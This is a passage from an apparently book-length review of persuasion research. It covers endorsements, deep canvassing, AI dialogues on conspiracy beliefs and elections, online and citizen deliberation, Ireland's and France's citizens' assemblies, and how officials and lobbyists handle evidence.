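| Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist, endorses it (October 2020) | +5.5 | None detected |
| Biden endorses the vaccine (spring 2021) | −9.7 | No clear difference |
| Official guidance on masks (June 2021) | +6.0 | None detected |
| Facts about a coming winter surge and boosters (late 2022) | More than +8 | None detected |

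The mask guidance changed support for the recommended policy, while the other effects are on willingness to be vaccinated. Trump's and Biden's endorsements backfired, although neither was an argument. The Biden result comes only from people who were still unvaccinated after the vaccine was in use, and they may have been unusually suspicious of politicians.

Fauci's results suggest that experts can persuade people across party lines, but by spring 2021 his average effect was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. Trump had attacked him in the meantime, but the people still unvaccinated were also a different group, so the experiments can't show which change mattered.

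Experts can damage their standing by taking political sides. An experiment found that learning of the scientific journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' opinion of the journal. *A Reproduction of “Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise”* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) confirmed a strong effect on views of *Nature* but found weaker evidence that people also lost trust in scientists generally.

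People can trust a speaker much more without agreeing with her much more. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Americans heard about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On scales from 0 to 10, they trusted a speaker from their own party 1.0 to 1.3 points more than one from the other party, but their support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher. A well-liked spokesman may therefore win less support for a proposal than his popularity suggests.

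Listeners also consider what a speaker stands to gain. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued that courts should have less power, but persuasive when he argued that they should have more. Cohen's students likewise rated the generous welfare programme higher if Republicans supported it than if Democrats did, and there was weaker evidence that they preferred the harsh one when Democrats supported it. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger* (2023), Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst played people speeches on immigration by Trump and Barack Obama, or the same words read by an actor. The words were more persuasive from the leader than from the actor only when the leader gave his own party a message it did not expect.

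In a field experiment in October 2021, researchers tried to use this effect to increase vaccination. They spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports an average gain of 103 vaccinations per county across 1,014 counties, or about 104,000 in all. If that is right, each additional vaccination cost about a dollar in advertising. But a gain this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the advertisements had no effect, so the estimate is weak evidence.

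Testimony is even more credible when the speaker gives something up to offer it. An employee who warns about her company's product while hoping for a promotion elsewhere has little to lose, whereas someone who gives up a job to speak, as an AI researcher did in 2026, has made a sacrifice. That sacrifice is evidence that she believes what she says, but it does not show that she is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Listeners still need to know whether she was in a position to judge.

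### When deferring is reasonable

Following a party can be reasonable, because a voter with a job doesn't have time to study every tax bill. If her party's legislators broadly share her values and have staff who have read the bill, their position is some evidence of whether she would support it after reading it herself. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand similarly interpret their results as evidence that people treat a leader's position as useful information and weigh it alongside the argument. In their experiment, the leader's position and the argument had separate effects, which fits this interpretation but doesn't show that people gave the leader's position the right weight.

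A listener can reasonably defer to a source who knows more than she does, who either shares her goals or reports honestly on a matter of fact, and who would have said something different if the facts were different. A leader who has taken both sides of an issue for reasons unrelated to its merits, as Trump had on some of the issues in Barber and Pope's study, offers little guidance about which side is right, however much his supporters trust him. A party that always opposes whatever the other party proposes also offers little guidance.

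Cohen's liberal students are harder to judge. A student who learned that 95 percent of House Democrats supported a meagre welfare programme might reasonably have suspected that the report left something out, perhaps that the alternative was no programme at all. But the students denied that their party had influenced them much, and people who do not realise they are deferring to a party will not ask whether it deserves their trust.

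Sometimes a listener shouldn't accept an argument even if she can't answer it. The language model that argued for conspiracy theories was about as persuasive as the one that argued against them, so a participant who found its case convincing had learned little about whether the theory was true. A good response would have been to say that she couldn't fault the argument but would ask a historian. This differs from motivated reasoning if she would be just as cautious about an equally slick argument for her own side, and if the historian could change her mind.

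## Arguing in conversation and in groups

In conversation, a voter can say which claim she doubts, and the campaigner can answer that doubt instead of guessing at it, as the writer of a leaflet must. She may also tell him something he didn't know. Until AI models could hold conversations, every conversation with a voter took up a person's time, so campaigners had reason to ask whether talking to voters was worth that time and which part of the conversation persuaded them.

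### Deep canvassing

Campaigners at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing, in which canvassers stay on the doorstep for about ten minutes and spend much of that time asking questions. Most other canvassers deliver a message and leave. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested deep canvassing in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination.

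The canvasser named her organisation and told the voter that he might one day have to vote on the law. She asked what he thought of it and showed him a video with arguments on both sides. Then she asked about a time when people had judged him for being different, and encouraged him to compare it with what transgender people go through. At the end she asked whether the conversation had changed his mind, and how. Canvassers trained in this method do not criticise what voters say, even when it is hostile.

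The 501 voters in the experiment had either this conversation or a placebo one about recycling. In later surveys, those who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly than the placebo group did on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for attitudes to groups. The difference lasted for at least three months. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

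The evidence that the conversations increased support for the law is weaker. The first two follow-up surveys found no difference. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they registered this explanation publicly and added a definition to the later surveys. Support for the law was then 0.36 points higher, on a scale from −3 to +3, among voters who had had the full conversation. The gap was 0.40 points after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws and 0.30 points at three months, but these last two results pass only the more lenient form of the usual statistical test.

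An independent test was badly needed because in 2015 the journal *Science* had retracted a celebrated study of the same organisation's canvassing on same-sex marriage, after one of its authors could not produce the original data.

### Which part of the conversation matters

The Miami conversations mixed information, stories, listening and reflection. Kalla and Broockman tried to separate these elements in three further experiments with 6,869 voters (*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, 2019). The first experiment concerned unauthorised immigrants and took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections. In the full version of the conversation, canvassers told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. A shorter version left out the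 stories but kept the corrections of common misconceptions and the arguments for more generous policies.

The full version shifted attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over the following months, while the version with arguments alone had no detectable effect. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 0.08 would be 2 points. The share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. These averages include voters who ended the conversation almost at once. Among those who stayed long enough to give an opinion, the estimated effect was 0.12 standard deviations.

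The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the short ones 5, so the extra time may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment, and that adding arguments to lengthen the short conversations would have changed their content as well as their length.

Later tests suggest that voters do not need to tell their own story. In the second experiment, on transgender people, canvassers who only showed voters a video of other people's stories did as well as those who also exchanged stories with them. In the third, telephone conversations had about half the effect. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, found that conversations worked just as well without asking voters to recall a similar experience, as long as voters heard about the experience of someone in the group.

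Canvassers may not even need to listen well to change people's attitudes. For *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers held video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers decided at random whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. Good listening gave people a better impression of the canvasser and made them think more about the message. But the story changed attitudes just as much without good listening, both immediately and five weeks later.

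This is evidence against the popular explanation that people change their minds because someone finally listened to them. Listening could still matter in door-to-door canvassing, where a voter who feels judged can end the conversation before hearing any story. People who had agreed to a video call were less likely to leave than voters at the door.

Deep canvassing is open about its purpose and gives voters plenty of time to speak. But voters' objections could not change the campaign's position, and canvassers asked voters how their minds had changed without having to answer the same question. Canvassing may still affect the activists who do it. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman report data from three campaigns suggesting that activists become less hostile to the other side after trying to persuade people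 who disagree with them. Activists can become less hostile, though, without conceding anything on the policy.

### Arguing with a machine

Several influential theories in psychology hold that people believe in conspiracy theories to meet a psychological need, such as a sense of control, and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, considered whether believers had instead rarely met good evidence against their own version of the theory.

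Researchers asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they accepted and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent, so a typical person who had rated a theory 80 out of 100 would then rate it about 64. The reduction was still there two months later. More than a quarter of believers became unsure of the theory after conversations that averaged less than eight and a half minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024). Most still believed it, though less firmly. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

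Follow-up studies tried to find out why this worked. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants. Most changes made little difference, but the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. People may also trust a machine to be neutral or feel less embarrassed about giving way to one. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this explanation with 955 people and found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice.

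Elections are harder to influence, because voters already know a good deal about the candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. In the American experiment, about 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The researchers also told the model to be respectful and factual and to take account of each person's stated preferences. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards the model's candidate, and the effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate. A third of the effect remained after a month. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of 10 points or more. This fits the pattern in doorstep campaigning, which also influences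 ballot measures more easily than general elections.

Lin and colleagues also ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with similar results, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Talking about policy worked better than talking about the candidate's personality, and among 27 rhetorical strategies, giving facts was one of the best predictors of success. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. Some of the models' factual claims were wrong, though, and in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates.

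### Whether the exchange itself persuades

None of these experiments shows that people changed their minds because they could answer back. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested that directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. Some participants read a single general message, and others read one tailored to their characteristics and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued with them. A fourth had a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for change.

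The general message, the tailored message and the argument all did about equally well, although the researchers had expected the general message to do worst. Most of the approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to do best, was often the weakest, and on immigration its effect on attitudes was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments could have missed differences of about a point, but they would have detected the large advantage that theories of tailoring and active thinking predict.

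Conversation is sometimes more persuasive than a single message. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 40 percent further than a 200-word message from the same model. This result may differ from that of Argyle and colleagues because a long conversation can hold more information than a short message, whereas their conversations made much the same arguments as their single messages.

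Moving towards the other side's position also mostly did not make participants more willing to see its supporters as reasonable or worthy of respect. The exception was the interactive conversations about schools, in which the model often produced arguments for tolerance.

### Facts in one setting, stories in another

The results on AI seem to conflict with those on canvassing. Facts accounted for much of the chatbots' persuasive effect, but canvassers who offered corrections and arguments without stories had no detectable effect.

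The subject probably explains part of the difference. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag appears to wave has a reason that facts can refute. Dislike of a group often doesn't rest on any particular claim, so a canvasser can correct a statistic about immigration without changing how the voter feels. The speakers also had different resources, since a volunteer with a script can't match a model that has detailed information about almost any theory. Canvassers might have done better with arguments if they could have answered each voter's objection in depth.

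Rapport is a less convincing explanation for the canvassers' success, because their stories worked without attentive listening. It also doesn't explain the AI results. The motivational interviews, which consisted entirely of questions and encouragement and offered no new information, did poorly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models that imitated deep canvassing persuaded less than models given only the basic instruction to persuade.

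In both settings, people seem to have responded mainly to something they had not heard before. For a believer in a conspiracy theory, this might be an engineering report, and for a voter who knows no immigrants, it might be the story of what happened to one. A true story is evidence, but weak evidence, because the campaign chooses which stories to tell. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has yet compared facts and stories on the same subject, with the same speakers and the same amount of time.

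Participants could easily overlook how lopsided the AI conversations were. The models replied closely to each objection, which is much of what people want from a partner in argument, but the researchers had fixed the model's side in advance. Even if a believer made an excellent point and the model conceded it, the next participant would have talked to the same model with the same instructions.

### Concession and refutation on Reddit

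On r/ChangeMyView, both sides of a discussion are usually human. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) used language models to label ten kinds of move in replies from a collection of about 3,000 discussions, then estimated how each move was related to whether a delta was awarded. The table gives the five moves with a statistically significant relationship. A positive number means that a delta was more likely.

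| Move in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding a point or offering a compromise | +0.86 |
| Showing empathy or building rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging the poster's assumptions or arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting or changing the subject | −0.48 |

Posters were more likely to change their minds when replies conceded something, and less likely when replies attacked their reasoning. The sizes of these associations are harder to interpret than their directions, because the model lets the effect of each move vary with how promising the discussion already looked.

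Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession establishes common ground, which makes the listener more willing to accept the evidence that follows. A concession may also make the speaker's remaining claims more credible, because it shows that the speaker will give up weak ones.

However, the study is correlational, so its results have other possible explanations. Posters who sound open to persuasion may attract friendlier replies. A commenter who concedes half the poster's case is also asking for a smaller change of view, and posters can award a delta for even a small change. The category for logic and evidence may also include replies that mention evidence without using it well. The study therefore doesn't show that evidence puts people off. Testing the effect of concessions would require an experiment that adds a concession to some replies at random and leaves the argument otherwise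 unchanged.

The commenters could change their minds too, unlike the AI accounts in the Zurich experiment. But the forum's rules don't allow anyone to award a delta to the original poster, so a count of deltas misses every commenter whom the poster persuaded. The count also doesn't show whether a commenter conceded a point because the poster was right or because the commenter had learned that conceding helps persuade people.

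### Why groups can reason better than their members

People are often poor at finding faults in their own reasoning. In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in their argumentative theory that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments, and only secondarily to reach the truth alone. If so, people should produce one-sided and somewhat lazy arguments for their own views but examine other people's arguments with care. This laziness does little harm in conversation, because a speaker can offer the first reason that comes to mind and improve it if anyone objects.

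A well-known logic puzzle illustrates the advantage of reasoning with other people. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose the A and the 4, but the answer is the A and the 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but any letter behind the 4 is consistent with it.

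In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, but 15 out of 20 small groups solved it. If a student in a group wants to turn over the 4, it can be enough for someone to ask what she would learn from it. Other experiments suggest that groups reach the right answer more because of good arguments than because of confident speakers. In a study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, people justified their answers to a set of problems and then saw one of their own arguments presented as somebody else's. More than half of those who did not recognize the argument as their own rejected it.

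These results fit the theory but don't establish how reasoning evolved. They also come from problems whose answers anyone can check once somebody has explained them, unlike the question of whether abortion should be legal. And the mechanism depends on disagreement, because a group whose members all favour the same conclusion will not supply the objections. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded groups tend to adopt a more extreme version of their original view.

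### Deliberation among citizens

Organisers of deliberative events try to ensure disagreement by bringing together people with different views, and they appoint moderators to make sure that everyone can speak. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) examines one such event in June 2010, when thousands of Americans met in 19 cities to discuss the national debt. The organisers assigned people to tables by shuffling numbered cards. The study covers 2,793 people at 339 tables, usually of about ten, who gave their views on six proposals before and after the day's discussion.

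Because the seating was random, the researchers could measure how people's tablemates affected them. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all tended to move to the right at more conservative tables and to the left at more liberal ones. Conservatives seated with conservatives did not move especially far, as Sunstein's argument implies they would, and neither did liberals seated with liberals. Participants answered the final survey privately, so they had little reason to pretend to agree. The researchers found the same pattern at an earlier event on health care in California.

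People who found the discussion informative were also more likely to have moved against their own leanings. Liberals among them became more supportive of spending cuts, and conservatives of higher taxes on the rich. This comparison was not randomised, so people may have called the discussion informative because it changed their minds. Group discussion also has a weakness if a participant's conclusion depends on which nine people she is randomly seated with, because she is then responding to the arguments raised at her table, which may not be the best available.

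Larger studies have tracked how individuals move relative to one another. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two online deliberative polls, one with 6,342 participants in 32 countries and another with 1,529, and compared each with a control group that only answered the surveys. They used a statistic called Kendall's τ, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter. If τ is 0.296, the typical value in the first control group, the proportion of pairs of people who stay in the same order is

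(1 + 0.296) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.65.

Among people who had deliberated, τ was typically 0.248, so about 62 percent of pairs stayed in order. The extra reshuffling was modest but appeared on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. Opinions became more spread out after deliberation on 28 questions in the first poll and 4 in the second.

At a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, the researchers compared opinion change with what people said. A language model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, how well they justified the speaker's point and how new they were. On a 10-point scale, opinion rose by about 0.8 points more in a group whose statements were moderately supportive than in one whose statements were neutral. It rose by just over 1 point more in a group whose average justification rating was one point higher on a five-point scale.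 New ideas had no such association with opinion change.

The same pattern appeared among people who said nothing about the proposal, so it doesn't arise only because speakers were announcing changes they had already made. The study is still observational, and its measure of justification is narrow. The model scored statements on whether they included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story could score as high as a careful argument. Goyal and colleagues note that earlier studies of a few groups had linked opinion change to both reasons and personal experiences, but their own measure doesn't distinguish between them.

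Of these formats, deliberation gives participants the best chance of changing the other side's mind. Everyone at the table both speaks and listens, and the moderator has no position to defend. Participants were seated at random, and people on both the left and the right moved in response to the views around them, which is evidence that this influence is real.

### When governments take up the result

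People in a small group can persuade one another without affecting anyone else, but a government can connect their discussions to a decision, as Ireland did on abortion. In 1983, Irish voters added a constitutional amendment that gave a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's, which made almost all abortion illegal. In 2016, parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chosen to resemble the electorate and chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Over five weekends, the members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the law, and discussed the issue in small groups. In April 2017, 87 percent voted against keeping the amendment as it stood, and 64 percent voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy.

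Parliament had required the government to respond to every recommendation. A committee of members from all the main parties examined the assembly's report, heard its own witnesses and recommended repeal. Micheál Martin, who led the opposition party Fianna Fáil and had previously opposed abortion, said in January 2018 that the evidence to the committee had helped change his mind. In May, 66.4 percent of voters chose repeal, and by the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion up to twelve weeks of pregnancy.

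The assembly was only one cause of this change. Campaigners had worked for repeal for decades, and public opinion was already moving. We can't observe how the referendum would have gone without the assembly, and few voters had taken part in anything like its discussions. Its clearest contribution was to give politicians who had long avoided the subject specific proposals, along with evidence that ordinary citizens would support those proposals after hearing both sides.

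France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate had less success. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", and its 150 members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. He rejected three straight away, and the government and parliament dropped or weakened most of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the convention met again in early 2021, its members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The members had spent months questioning experts and each other, but the ministers and legislators who decided which proposals to keep had not taken part.

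## Putting evidence and arguments to officials

Because officials usually have the final say, many advocates take their case straight to them.

Unlike a voter, a legislator who changes her mind about a tax may have to defy her party and explain herself at the next election. She also hears from far more petitioners than she has time for. Scott, Collier and colleagues note in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* that policymakers are most likely to use research that is timely, relevant and brief. According to IDinsight's *Relational strategies for working with Parliaments in Africa*, parliaments' demand for evidence is "episodic and member-driven", and their top leaders change often.

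Evidence may not be the best way to get an official's attention. *Does scientific evidence capture the attention of policymakers?* (Rincón García, 2021) describes an experiment within a real advocacy campaign aimed at members of the European Parliament. Across all political groups, messages announcing ideas attracted more interest than messages announcing empirical evidence. But an official may be blamed if a programme fails, which gives her a practical reason to get the facts right that a voter lacks.

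### Briefing Brazilian mayors

Mayors in Brazil have wide powers over local policy, so convincing one covers several of the steps between an argument and a law. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research could convince them. They ran the experiment at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor presented trials in which such letters had led more people to pay their taxes, took questions and handed out a short summary. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

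Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32 percent were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers scaled up the 10.3-point figure to allow for invited mayors who stayed away, much as the New Haven turnout experiment allowed for people it had not reached. Inviting mayors, whether or not they came, raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points. The standard error on the 10.3 points is 5.3, so the 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to almost 21. The result is encouraging but imprecise. Tax officials in these towns, who had not been at the session, also gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work, which lends the result some support.

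Hjort and colleagues admit that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. They also chose an easy policy, since reminder letters are cheap and no party campaigns against them. A briefing on a more contested subject, such as AI risk, could well achieve less.

### How officials weigh a study

A simple formula describes how far someone moves after reading a study:

new belief = old belief + k × (study's result − old belief).

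Let k be the weight an official gives to a study, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts its result. If she expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 8 points and then reads a study that found 4, she will expect 6 points if her k is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, k should be higher when the study is more precise.

In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that the officials gave more weight to larger studies of early childhood programmes, though probably not enough. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, the weight officials gave to the study's result, relative to their own earlier estimate, should have been 11 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was only 1.8 times as high. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. On average,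 the officials did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports a similar test with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The policymakers expected aid programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did. They were also surer of their estimates, although they knew less about the studies.

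Participants then saw invented results that were either better or worse than they had expected. They shifted their estimates further towards the better results, with a k about 0.17 higher in one of the main analyses. The difference was smaller and unclear when the analysis left out unusual answers. Participants also paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies of a programme, a perfect reasoner would estimate its effect at 4.1 points, while a typical participant would estimate 4.5 and be too confident in that figure. The policymakers were not detectably more biased than the researchers.

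When the participants had to divide real money between programmes, they did respond to uncertainty. Those who saw wide margins of error for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less.

Officials can overlook the weakness of evidence when the reported effect is large. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They generally treated weak evidence as less informative than strong evidence, but when the reported effect was large, they found both equally persuasive. An advocate whose study reports a large effect can therefore expect to persuade officials even if the study is unreliable, at least until someone points out its flaws.

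### When the evidence favours the other side

Brazilian officials had little political stake in the childhood programmes. Danish city councillors had more at stake in an experiment in late 2014, in which researchers asked 954 of them to interpret figures on public and private services. Danish politicians have long disagreed about whether private companies should provide such services.

The councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two invented schools and had to say which school was doing better. As in Kahan's skin-cream problem, they needed to work out the percentages. The share of satisfied parents was 84 percent at one school and 75 percent at the other. Another version was about road maintenance. When the suppliers had neutral names such as "School A", about three quarters of the councillors answered correctly, and their political views made no difference.

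Labelling the suppliers "public" and "private" changed the councillors' answers. Among those with the strongest views, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the figures suited their views, but only 38 to 61 percent did when the figures did not. Ordinary Danes who took the same test were about as biased as the councillors.

More evidence did not reduce the gap between supporters and opponents of private provision. In a third test, the researchers gave councillors either one set of figures or five, all pointing the same way. When the private supplier was better, the gap in correct answers between the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents was 28 points with one set and 50 with five, mostly because supporters read the longer table more accurately. The gap was also wider with five sets when the public supplier was better, but that difference could have been chance.

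These results and the Brazilian ones are compatible if officials mainly misread evidence on questions that divide their parties. The tasks also differed, with officials reading a table in one experiment and revising an estimate in the other, and neither experiment measured how anyone voted. Officials can also accept an unwelcome result and then avoid running more trials. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes policymakers who lowered their opinion of a popular programme after a trial showed that it didn't work, but also became less interested in running experiments.

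### What cities did with their own results

City governments often don't adopt changes they have tested, even when their own staff helped design the trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments apply psychology. Most trials tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a clearer request to pay a traffic fine. City staff had helped design each trial, and legal and political objections had come up before it began. The cities adopted the new version in 27 percent of cases.

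| Trials | Share adopted (percent) |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25 |
| Effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25 |
| Effect was positive and statistically significant | 30 |
| Smallest third of effects | 17 |
| Largest third of effects | 38 |
| The city's contact person had left | 19 |
| The contact person was still there | 33 |
| The trial introduced a new letter or email | 12 |
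| The trial changed an existing letter or email | 67 |

The difference in adoption between the trials with the smallest and largest effects could have been chance. The gap between new and existing letters was too large to be chance, and it was five times as large as academics and specialists had predicted. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. If a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little effort. If the letter was new, it usually stopped when the trial did. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

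In a hypothetical choice, officials respond much more to a programme's results than to its politics or the type of evidence behind it. For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programmes and asked which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers varied 15 facts about each programme at random. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable politics, such as a supportive city council, added 8.9 points over unfavourable politics. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or a focus group made a difference of only 2.2 points, which could have been due to chance.

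The wording of results also mattered. If a programme raises the share of people who pay on time from 10 to 15 percent, an advocate can truthfully describe this as a gain of 5 percentage points, an increase of 50 percent, or both. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they saw the percentage increase.

Only 0.7 percent of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and only 2.5 percent of the participants were elected, so the sample may be unusually interested in evidence. But the results probably differ from those of the 73 trials mainly because recommending a programme in a survey takes no work, while in the real cities someone had to find the time and money to keep sending the letter.

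Officials may also have aims that a trial does not measure. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) found that paying people in Japan to walk added about 1,000 steps a day, while donating to charity on their behalf added none. Local officials and private-sector employees had greatly overestimated the effect of the donations. But their choices between policies showed that they also cared about outcomes other than steps, so correcting their estimates might not have persuaded them to drop the donation scheme.

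Advocates do better to find an existing form, inspection or budget line and propose a change to it. A proposal that requires a new routine needs a senior official who will make sure the routine survives.

### What lobbyists achieve

Many of the people who bring information to legislators are lobbyists. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures. In the first, a disabled military veteran who advocated for other veterans met legislators in their offices and briefed them on bills that the researchers had chosen at random. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information. The researchers then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, which means adding their names as public supporters.

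Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills they had no briefing on, 13.5 percent of those the advocate had explained and 26.7 percent of those the staff member had explained. But by chance, two popular bills had come up more often in the staff member's briefings. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated his effect at 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could not be distinguished from zero. Their conclusion that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists therefore depends partly on an experiment the year before, in which the same staff member's briefings had raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

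In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed information to around 200 legislators and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. Hardly any tweeted, with or without the information. But tweets are a poor measure of private influence, and the lobbyists made contact late, when the content of the proposals was largely settled.

Other experiments also suggest that the information itself has little effect. In one, a call from an interest group did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, although calls from constituents may have. In another, lobbyists won over legislators by taking their staff to dinner, but not by making their case in the capitol building.

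For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues chose 98 issues at random from those on which groups were lobbying the US government, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. Policy stayed the same on about 60 percent of the issues, but when it changed, it usually changed substantially. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time.

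Money can still help, though. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects earlier contests, which well-funded groups had often won. Those groups now only have to prevent change, and they can do that by raising doubts about cost or feasibility until Congress runs out of time. Advocates also seldom managed to redefine an issue, because opponents kept describing it in the old way.

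Information seems to matter in congressional hearings, where witnesses testify before the committees that consider bills. Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh (2007) analysed testimony on a random sample of policy proposals and found that Congress was more likely to enact a proposal when its supporters offered more information indicating that it would work. This correlation may not show that the information influenced Congress, because committee leaders choose most of the witnesses, and a chairman who already intends to pass a bill can invite experts who support it.

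### Whose preferences become policy

Persuading the public might still move officials indirectly. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies with what the US government did in the following four years. After accounting for the influence of organised interest groups and affluent people (those near the top tenth of incomes), they found that the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when 20 percent of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when 80 percent did.

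The main criticism is that the two income groups usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent. Estimating each group's separate influence depends on differences in their preferences, which were mostly small.

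Gilens and Page themselves observed that ordinary citizens often get what they want because affluent citizens want it too. The dispute is about whether officials respond to the majority or merely happen to agree with it. Either way, even a policy that most affluent people favour fails more often than it passes, so winning over the public is usually not enough to get a policy adopted.

### Problems, proposals and politics

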